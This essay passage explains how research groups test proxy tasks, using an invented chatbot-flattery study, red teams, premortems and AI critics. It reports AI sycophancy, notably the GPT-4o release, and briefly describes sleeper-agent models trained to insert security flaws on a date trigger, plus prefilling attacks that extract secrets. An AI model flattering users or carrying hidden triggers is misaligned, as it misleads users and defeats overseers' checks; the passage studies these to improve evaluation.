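It seems enough to record both whether the method improved the score and whether a prediction about the model's internals came true, rather than commit to one aim or the other as the critics want. Google DeepMind's team already allows such predictions as proxy tasks. The second result matters in practice because, as *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues, people who understand why a fix works can better tell when it will stop working.

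### Structural proxies

Another response to Greenblatt's worry is to look for better proxies among problems that already occur. A *structural proxy* is a natural problem in current AI that arises from the same process as a future one, even if the two look different. To find one, researchers start from the process that would cause the behaviour they fear and look for other things it causes today. This differs from making a model organism, where they usually pick the behaviour first and train it in.

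Jailbreaks are one candidate proxy. They exploit the difference between what developers wanted a model to learn and what it learned, and the same kind of difference could cause a future model to acquire the wrong values. A separate filter that blocks jailbreaks would reduce successful attacks, but it wouldn't help with the values problem because it would leave the model unchanged. Progress on that problem would require changing how the model generalises from its training.

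Another candidate is unfaithful reasoning, as a stand-in for getting a very capable AI to report what it really knows. Making a model's answers consistent wouldn't solve this problem, because the model could learn to consistently tell people what they already believe.

Structural proxies are less artificial than planted flaws, but they assume that today's problem and the future one share a cause. A group would have to write down this assumption and defend it. Structural proxies also can't cover dangers that have no counterpart in current models. They may be most useful for identifying methods that are likely to fail, since a method that can't solve the present version of a problem is unlikely to solve a harder one.

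An artificial problem is sometimes a better choice than a natural one. *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot*, a comment on the Google DeepMind essay, uses the example of prefilling, in which an auditor writes the first words of a model's answer and lets the model continue. Prefilling can make current models reveal secrets, partly because they don't check for it. The commenter suggests building a model organism with knowledge of prefilling, to see whether the technique would still work on a model that does check for it.

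In the discussion that followed, a defender of the essay agreed that a model organism is good for testing one specific property that researchers expect in future models. He was more sceptical of exploring one freely and hoping the discoveries would apply elsewhere, and he preferred a real model whenever it offered a good proxy. That seems a sensible rule for choosing a replacement. If the old proxy failed because it lacked one known feature of the target, a group can build a model with that feature, but if nobody knows why it failed, a real model is more likely to reveal what was missing.

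## A full examination worked through: a test for flattery in chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which covers both agreeing with people when they are wrong and praising them more than they deserve.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before the release. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. OpenAI treats them as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.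 OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a clearer warning. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Either way, the testers had only their impressions to weigh against the A/B test, in which users were more likely to come back to the new version every day.

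A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also measured what users liked, so it could favour the same answers. OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

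### An invented example

Suppose a research group wants a chatbot that doesn't flatter people in long personal conversations. The group and its numbers are invented. Its proxy task is 500 single questions in which the user states a wrong answer, such as "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. Is that right?", and the group measures how often the model agrees. The original model agrees 40 per cent of the time. Training method A cuts this to 8 per cent, method B to 15 and method C to 22. With 500 questions, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to luck, so the group is ready to announce that A works best.

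The group has written down that it will stop choosing methods by this score if the top-scoring method isn't clearly better than the original model in long conversations.

It has also checked that the original model answers all 500 questions correctly when the user offers no opinion. Otherwise, it would count some wrong answers as flattery when the model just didn't know the right one. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 questions that assume something false. One small model failed to give the correct position on 37 of them before the simulated user applied any pressure.

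### How could the score improve without less flattery?

A model that always disagrees with the user would score a perfect 0 per cent. To catch this, the group adds 500 questions where the user's answer is right. Method A wrongly contradicts the user on 35 per cent of them, B on 6 and C on 5, compared with 4 for the original model.

The two sets together show how well each model distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong. The last column below is the rate of agreement with right users minus the rate with wrong ones.

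| Model (invented figures) | Agrees with wrong users | Agrees with right users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 96% | 56 points |
| Method A | 8% | 65% | 57 points |
| Method B | 15% | 94% | 79 points |
| Method C | 22% | 95% | 73 points |
| Always disagrees | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Method A is hardly better than the original at telling the two apart. It has mostly made the model more likely to disagree with everyone.

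Real models show a similar trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggested answers to models, half of them wrong and half correcting the model's own mistakes. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time, so Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less likely to follow good sources. *SWAY* (2026) found that a similar instruction made two Claude models disagree with users more than they otherwise would, but made a Llama model more sycophantic.

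The group's new questions only test whether a model contradicts things it already knows. A harder test is whether it can learn from a user who knows better. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests this by taking 1,000 questions that models had got wrong and adding a user who tentatively suggests the right answer.

### What does the score leave out?

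The group's questions have factual answers, and each conversation ends after one reply. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a chatbot praises poor work or gives in to a user who keeps insisting.

Adding more factual questions would reveal very little about praise. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's praise exceeded what the user's contribution deserved, given the user's expected ability. Warm congratulations for simple arithmetic may suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9 per cent of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3 per cent of replies about chemistry. The exact rates depend on how much praise counts as excessive, and two experienced teachers who judged this reached an agreement of only 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the gap between the subjects is far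 too large for such disagreements to explain.

How long a user persists also matters. In Tang and colleagues' tests, a second model played a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. On questions that assumed something false, GPT-5.6 Terra had failed on 25 per cent within 5 turns and 65 per cent within 25. Conversation length also affected comparisons between models. On questions built around a stereotype, GPT-5.6 Terra never gave in within 5 turns, while Claude Sonnet 5 did on 9 per cent. By 25 turns, the figures were 20 and 21 per cent respectively. Models weakened their position after 44.3 per cent of emotional appeals, compared with 26.2 per cent across all tactics, which is worrying for a group interested in personal conversations.

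*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used gentler conversations with five replies each, and found that 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures cited by its judge came after the first reply. An even spread would already give 80 per cent, because four of the five replies come after the first. Still, a test that stops after one reply would miss nearly all of these failures.

Pulipaka and colleagues also measured whether a model that stops flattering people becomes cold, which the invented group hadn't thought to do. Telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritise accuracy cut its failure rate on the sycophancy scenarios from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent, but raised it from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent on separate scenarios about acknowledging what users had shared. An earlier benchmark, ELEPHANT, counts any acknowledgment of a user's feelings towards its sycophancy scores. Pulipaka's team had a model write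 200 deliberately cold replies, which came close to the best possible result on ELEPHANT, though more than half failed the team's own test of whether a reply responds to the person.

The group therefore tells its graders that sympathy alone isn't flattery. It also asks them to record coldness separately, as a warning sign.

### Does the result hold in long conversations?

The group now recruits 400 volunteers to talk at length about their own problems. It randomly assigns each volunteer to the original model or to one trained with method A, B or C, with 100 conversations per model. Graders read the conversations without knowing which model was used, and mark those that contain flattery.

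The group could have used simulated users, which would be cheaper, but existing simulations are deliberately difficult. Tang and colleagues' simulated user may never concede, and Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and generally kept the one that a test model failed. Such tests expose weaknesses well, but they can't show how often chatbots flatter users in ordinary use.

The group also can't assume that real conversations raise every model's rate by the same amount. Jain, Park and colleagues (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people, then asked models for personal advice with and without this background. A summary of the user, like those chatbots keep as memory, was associated with a 45 per cent increase in overly agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 16 per cent increase from GPT 4.1 Mini.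 GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

In the invented results, graders find flattery in 33 per cent of conversations with the original model, 30 per cent with A, 14 per cent with B and 16 per cent with C. Method A, which had the best score on the 500 questions, reduces flattery the least in these conversations.

With only 100 conversations for each model, the group has to check how much of this could be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to quantify the precision of comparisons between models. For two independent groups of *n* conversations with flattery rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual 95 per cent interval is

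(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For A and B, this gives

0.30 − 0.14 ± 1.96 √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.14 × 0.86/100) = 0.16 ± 0.11

The difference is 16 points, give or take 11, so B is probably better by somewhere between 5 and 27 points.

| Comparison (invented figures) | Difference in flattery | Give or take | What the group can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and A | 3 points | 13 | No clear benefit from A |
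| Original and B | 19 points | 11 | B reduces flattery |
| Original and C | 17 points | 12 | C reduces flattery |
| A and B | 16 points | 11 | B is better than A |
| B and C | 2 points | 10 | Either could be better |

If the group corrects for making three comparisons among its methods, the margin for A and B grows to about 14 points, which is still less than 16.

The margin would probably also be wider if ten volunteers had each held ten conversations with a model, because one person who fishes for compliments could affect ten results.

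Grading is another source of error. When Pulipaka and colleagues had people score conversations for sycophancy, agreement between them averaged 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If graders make mistakes at the same rate for every model, differences between models will tend to look smaller than they are. The invented group should have a second person grade a sample of the conversations and discuss disagreements with the first grader, still without knowing which model produced each conversation.

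### The decision

The results meet the stop condition. Method A had the best score on the 500 questions, but in long conversations the group can't distinguish it from the original model. Because the proxy has failed, the group chooses to replace its headline measure with the share of long conversations that contain flattery.

The group keeps the old questions as a check for relapse, because they take minutes to run and the conversations take weeks. If a later version trained with B gives in on 30 per cent of them instead of 15, the group will know before it recruits any volunteers that something has gone wrong. It also runs versions of the questions in which the user is right, so that a model can't pass by disagreeing with everyone. The group no longer treats a good score on these questions as evidence that a method works in long conversations.

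OpenAI later combined a fixed test with a measurement in real use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, a fall of about 64 per cent. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. The agreement between the two measures is encouraging, but this is a single comparison between two models, and the real traffic was a random sample of replies rather than whole conversations. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of score produced all these figures, they could all miss the same kinds of flattery.

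Pulipaka and colleagues cite Goodhart's law when they ask developers not to train on their benchmark. The invented group likewise keeps its graded conversations out of training.

The group drops method A. A might work if its training included users who are right, but changed this way it would be a new method, and the group would have to test it from the beginning.

Choosing between B and C requires more data. With 400 conversations for each, the margin would shrink from 10 points to about 5. If the true difference is only 2 points, the group would need roughly 5,000 conversations for each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, which is hardly worth the effort. The group decides to grade 300 more for each and fixes that number in advance, because stopping as soon as one method led could mean choosing one that was ahead only by chance. If the group still can't tell B and C apart,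 it will use whichever is cheaper to train.

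## Making the examination a habit of the group

The invented group gave up method A, its top-scoring method, without complaint. Real researchers might have spent months on it, and they would have had little reason to doubt a score that was moving the way they hoped. People look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The applicants did a coding task in which a simple error led to either an expected or an unexpected result, chosen at random. They were 20 per cent more likely to detect the error when the result was unexpected.

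A group usually expects its proxy score to rise, so it is least likely to find the faults that raise the score. It can partly correct for this by examining the proxy at fixed points, whether or not anything looks wrong, and by involving someone who has no stake in the score being right.

### Who should attack the proxy?

| Critic | Main advantage | Main weakness | What the critic needs |
|---|---|---|---|
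| The researchers themselves | They know where they cut corners and can run a check the same day | They mostly check disappointing results | Fixed dates and a stop condition written earlier |
| A colleague outside the project | Has no stake in the method and costs a few hours | May be too polite, or share the field's assumptions | Raw outputs as well as slides |
| A standing internal team | Has time, and access to unreleased models | Works for the same employer | A right to an answer before the decision |
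| Paid outsiders | Have different training and no career in the group | Need time to learn the project | Full data and code, and a neutral judge |

Critics of different kinds are more useful than several of the same kind. Suppose each critic has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a fault. If five critics notice faults independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If all five trained in the same place and tend to miss the same things, the chance could stay close to 30 per cent.

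A group of four people is too small for a standing red team, but it can start by asking a colleague to spend a few hours examining the proxy. That isn't enough when a company uses a proxy to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### A standing team at Anthropic

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Evan Hubinger announced in January 2024, has the job of finding ways the company's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail. Under the original plan, other staff would run the evaluations that determine when Anthropic should pause or take other precautions, and the stress-testers would assess whether those evaluations and the commitments attached to them were good enough.

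The team later took on a formal role. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about catastrophic risk, Anthropic writes a report on a model's dangerous capabilities and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) describes the team as a "second line of defense" that looks for holes in both reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to go ahead. The team can make sure they hear an objection, but it can't stop them. Hubinger's talk gives no example of a decision that the review changed, so the review's influence is hard to judge.

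The team also builds model organisms. For its "sleeper agents" work, researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year. Safety training then failed to remove this behaviour. The result challenged the assumption that ordinary safety training would fix a deceptive model if one appeared, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one would appear.

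People who build test cases to criticize other work need critics of their own. Filan (2024), in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an interview, discusses whether sleeper agents properly model deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect other goals. Developers may also improve their techniques against the team's model organisms until the techniques work on little else. The team saw this danger early and expected to hold back some of the more natural model organisms as a final test. The danger is real, because the 2025 work that Hubinger lists includes the hidden-goal experiment, and Marks's team later used the model from that experiment to develop its auditing agents.

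### Paying strangers to find faults

The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in a 2020 *Nature* column that scientists should recruit their own critics while they can still change a study, instead of waiting for peer review. Cursor's *Successful test with ‘red team’ for criticism on research plan*, an article from his university in Eindhoven, compares peer review to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted.

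Lakens and several colleagues then tried the idea on a finished manuscript by Nicholas Coles and others about whether smiling makes people happier by itself or because someone has told them it does. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) report in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* that 22 people volunteered. The organisers chose five at random to cover the subject, the design, the statistics, the reproducibility of the code, and a "wildcard" category. Each critic received $200, three weeks, and full access to the materials, data and code. The organisers also gave money to charity for each important error the critics found.

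The critics filed 107 reports, which Ruben Arslan, the neutral judge, reduced to 18 separate problems, five of them major. (Cursor reports six critical errors, but the charity total of $660 fits only five, at $100 for a major error and $10 or $20 for a minor one.) The exercise cost $1,660, or $332 per major error, not counting Arslan's and the authors' time. The critics worked for about 12 hours each, so their fee came to roughly $17 an hour.

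Two of the major errors were unknown limitations of a key manipulation, which is something the researchers did to participants to produce the effect under study. These two are the closest to a fault in a proxy. The other three concerned the calculation of how many participants the study needed, a misreported statistical test, and missing information about the sample. Coles and his co-authors held the paper back and began a new study.

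Lakens and Tiokhin rightly conclude only that the method is feasible, since nobody gave the same manuscript to ordinary reviewers for comparison. Some of their practical choices still seem worth copying. They didn't offer critics co-authorship, because a critic who wants a publication has a reason not to report a fatal flaw. They paid critics for their time as well as for the errors they found, and the critics later said the donations hadn't motivated them much.

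They also chose people likely to notice different things. Tiago Lubiana, the wildcard, writes in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* (2020) that he knew nothing about psychology but could look for statistical errors and read the code. *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team* (2020) says that Arslan became the judge partly because he had been sceptical of the research plans at a conference.

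Some versions are cheaper and more permanent. Arslan's *Bug Bounty Program* offers €10 to anyone who finds a coding error that changes a number in one of his supplements, and €400 for one that changes a paper's main conclusion. ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays reviewers bonuses of up to 2,500 Swiss francs. It also pays a paper's authors 250 francs for answering questions and sharing data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none (Dementia Researcher, *Cash for catching scientific errors*). The programme aims partly to estimate whether the benefits of paying for error detection exceed the costs, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page.

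These schemes mostly reward people for finding mistakes in code, numbers and reporting. A group that wants people to attack its proxy could add a prize, for example €200, for any method that beats the group's best score but plainly lacks the target property. Somebody could have won it with a detector that calls every statement a lie. The group can easily judge such a claim by running the method and looking at its output.

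### Does it help to imagine failure?

A premortem is a meeting at which a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method, and NWS's *The Pre‐Mortem*, a worksheet based on one of his books, allows about an hour for it. The leader announces that the plan has been a complete and embarrassing disaster, and everyone writes down possible reasons alone. They then take turns reading out one reason each until all have been read. The leader uses these reasons to strengthen the plan.

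In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing algorithms for people who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention. Collins retells this story in *The premortem* but calls the academic literature on the method thin.

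The best-known figure comes from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but didn't assess their quality. Collins points out that Klein later wrote that the technique improves people's ability to identify reasons *correctly* by 30 per cent. Klein's claim treats the number of reasons as a proxy for their quality, without evidence that one tracks the other.

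In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu pandemic, under five conditions. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. That helps if the students were overconfident, but the experiment couldn't show whether they were. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students. In a second experiment with 43, they found no difference between doing the exercise alone and doing it in groups, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

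Stronger evidence comes from a 2016 experiment, also in Collins's summary, with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding rare and serious risks that people had missed in the real project the scenario was based on.

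Peabody's 2017 thesis, *Improving Planning*, measured how teams performed after planning. Fifty-two army cadets completed six timed field exercises, half of them after a premortem and half after the standard military procedure. Teams committed fewer fouls with the premortem and took no longer. The results were mixed when the premortem was compared with imagining the worst case. In one experiment with 72 people, the number of reasons or solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods, but in another with 82, the premortem produced more reasons.

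The largest test had less encouraging results. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it also led people to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. It did not affect whether they did anything to improve their results.

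None of these experiments tested a proxy task in research. The torpedo study is the most relevant, because its teams had to find faults in a technical plan and someone independent judged what they found. A premortem takes little enough effort to be worth trying on that evidence, with the question adapted to proxy tasks: "Our score went up every month for two years, and the method was useless when people needed it. Why?" Because of Gandhi's results, the group should require everyone to include at least one cause that the group itself chose, such as the dataset or the metric.

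### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a plan, whatever they really think. Experiments on management decisions, including one that Schweiger and colleagues published in 1986, found that groups using either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, a debate between opposing sets of assumptions, made better decisions than groups that simply sought consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) offer an explanation in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*. They found that groups using either method made significantly better recommendations than the average of what their members produced alone, but consensus groups didn't.

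Someone who really disagrees is even better than an assigned devil's advocate. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who the group knew privately agreed with the assigned position, one who it knew didn't, and one whose private view it didn't know. The sincere minority did better than all three on the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with. In an earlier study, an advocate playing a role seemed to prompt people to find more support for what they already thought, which may explain the difference.

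These results are compatible because Schweiger's experiments compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth's compared an assigned critic with a sincere dissenter. Studies of other outcomes broadly agree. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found, in a study of 201 employees and managers, that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their view. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had three-person groups make repeated investment decisions. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing choice when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may give people who already have doubts permission to voice them.

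These studies used management exercises and laboratory tasks, not research projects, but they suggest that a group looking for a critic should choose someone who doubts the proxy rather than rotate the role. If nobody doubts it, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* reports that Nemeth's closest substitute for a real doubter is to have someone spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong and then take questions about it.

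A group with a serious opponent can also run an adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides design the test together. For *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, two research teams agreed on the critical tests and registered their analyses and predictions before collecting data from 942 adults.

### AI systems as critics

By 2026 a group could also ask an AI model to criticise its work for very little money. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well models find errors in economics papers. They had used AI to generate 1,000 papers and couldn't afford to have people check them. Eighteen months before, early reasoning models had found about 30 per cent of the errors. The best models of February 2026 found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent.

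That figure comes from papers with one error each. Models did worse on papers with several, and their stated confidence was too unreliable to show when a person should check. The 99 per cent is also only a detection rate, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms with a different model. False alarms matter because researchers may soon stop reading warnings that are often wrong. If 20 of a laboratory's 100 claims have a serious fault, and an AI critic flags all 20 along with 24 of the 80 sound ones, more than half of its warnings are wrong.

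The benchmark also covers only errors in a fixed classification. People can check whether a reported result matches the code, but often nobody yet knows whether a model organism's lies resemble those of a future model. An AI critic is therefore most useful for checking code and data, and for attacks whose success the group can test directly. For example, the group can ask it to get the highest possible score on the proxy task without the target property. The group can then check the score itself, so it doesn't have to trust the critic's judgement.

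### A schedule

| Occasion | Who attacks | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The researchers and one colleague | List the assumptions, hold a premortem, run the simplest cheat |
| After a large gain in score | Someone who didn't produce the gain | Rerun the baselines, read high-scoring outputs, test the winner on fresh cases |
| Before publication | Someone who doubts the claim, or paid critics if a lot depends on it | Try to break the claim with full access to data and code |
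| When the models or data change | Whoever maintains the proxy | Repeat the checks it came closest to failing |

A gain is large if the group would announce it or change its plans because of it. Groups are most likely to skip the examination after a large gain, because people don't feel like looking for faults in good news. When AI agents do the optimising, a group could have a large gain every day, so it makes more sense to examine the proxy each time the group chooses a result to build on.

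The check for changed models is easy to forget because the group itself has done nothing new.

### A one-page form

The form below takes about an hour to fill in if the checks are already done. The group copies the first few rows from its written record of assumptions. The entries are what the invented chatbot group might have written before publication.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Occasion | Before publication |
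| Target | A chatbot that doesn't flatter people in long personal conversations |
| Proxy and metric | 500 questions with a wrong answer from the user; share on which the model agrees |
| Decision that depends on the score | Which training method to recommend |
| Weakest assumption | A model that resists one wrong answer also resists flattery in a long conversation |
| Best cheat found, and its score | Always disagree: 0 per cent, a perfect score |
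| What the metric leaves out | Excessive praise; users who keep insisting |
| Result on a different distribution | In long conversations, flattery falls from 33 to 30 per cent with method A and to 14 with B |
| Critic, and what the critic expected | A colleague who studies how people use chatbots; expected A to fail |
| Strongest objection, in the critic's words | "You've trained it to argue, and you're calling that honesty." |
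| Stop condition met? | Yes |
| Decision, and what changes | Replace the headline measure, drop A, keep the questions as a check for relapse |
| Next test, with a name and a date | 300 more conversations each for B and C; Priya, by 1 March |

The critic writes the objection because the researchers would probably soften it. If the group records what the critic expected, it can see after a few examinations whose predictions have been better.

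### How the habit fails

Groups can hold these examinations and still change nothing. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members, that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, the teams thought of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their games. In a research group, the warning signs are forms that could describe any project and a series of examinations after which every experiment went ahead as planned. It helps to end each examination by choosing one specific test to run, and to replace a critic whose objections have become predictable. Setting a quota of changes would be a mistake, because people would meet it with trivial ones.

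Critics are sometimes right but unable to change the decision. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company released it. A group has this problem if an outsider publishes a fault that someone inside had already described. It seems enough to let critics demand one test, and to require the decision-maker to answer the strongest objection in writing before acting. A veto would be excessive, since critics will often be wrong. An objection that meets a stop condition should carry more weight, because the group accepted that condition before it knew who would benefit.

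Criticism can also lead a group to abandon an idea before anyone has tried it. Any early proxy has obvious faults, and a clever critic can make a promising direction look hopeless within an hour. If a group regularly drops projects after meetings rather than after experiments, its critics have too much power. During a fixed period of exploration, criticism should only add tests or narrow claims, and the group should wait until the period ends to decide whether to stop. Critics can also help look for remedies. In the lockdown experiment, the students who had done a premortem lost the most confidence in the plan, but they also regained the most after thinking of solutions.

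The hardest problem is that researchers get papers, funding and promotion for rising scores. Someone who shows that the group's benchmark is broken may leave several colleagues without a publication. A sign of this problem is that a group reports every gain on its proxy but never publishes a measurement of the target beside it. One laboratory can't change what journals and funders reward, but its leader can give a well-documented proxy failure the same credit as a new method when deciding whom to promote. Chanin's audit of a benchmark suite he had helped create deserves this credit, and so does Ziegler's retrospective on the injury classifier. ERROR applies the same principle on a small scale by paying researchers 250 francs for opening their data to a critic, even if the critic finds a serious mistake.
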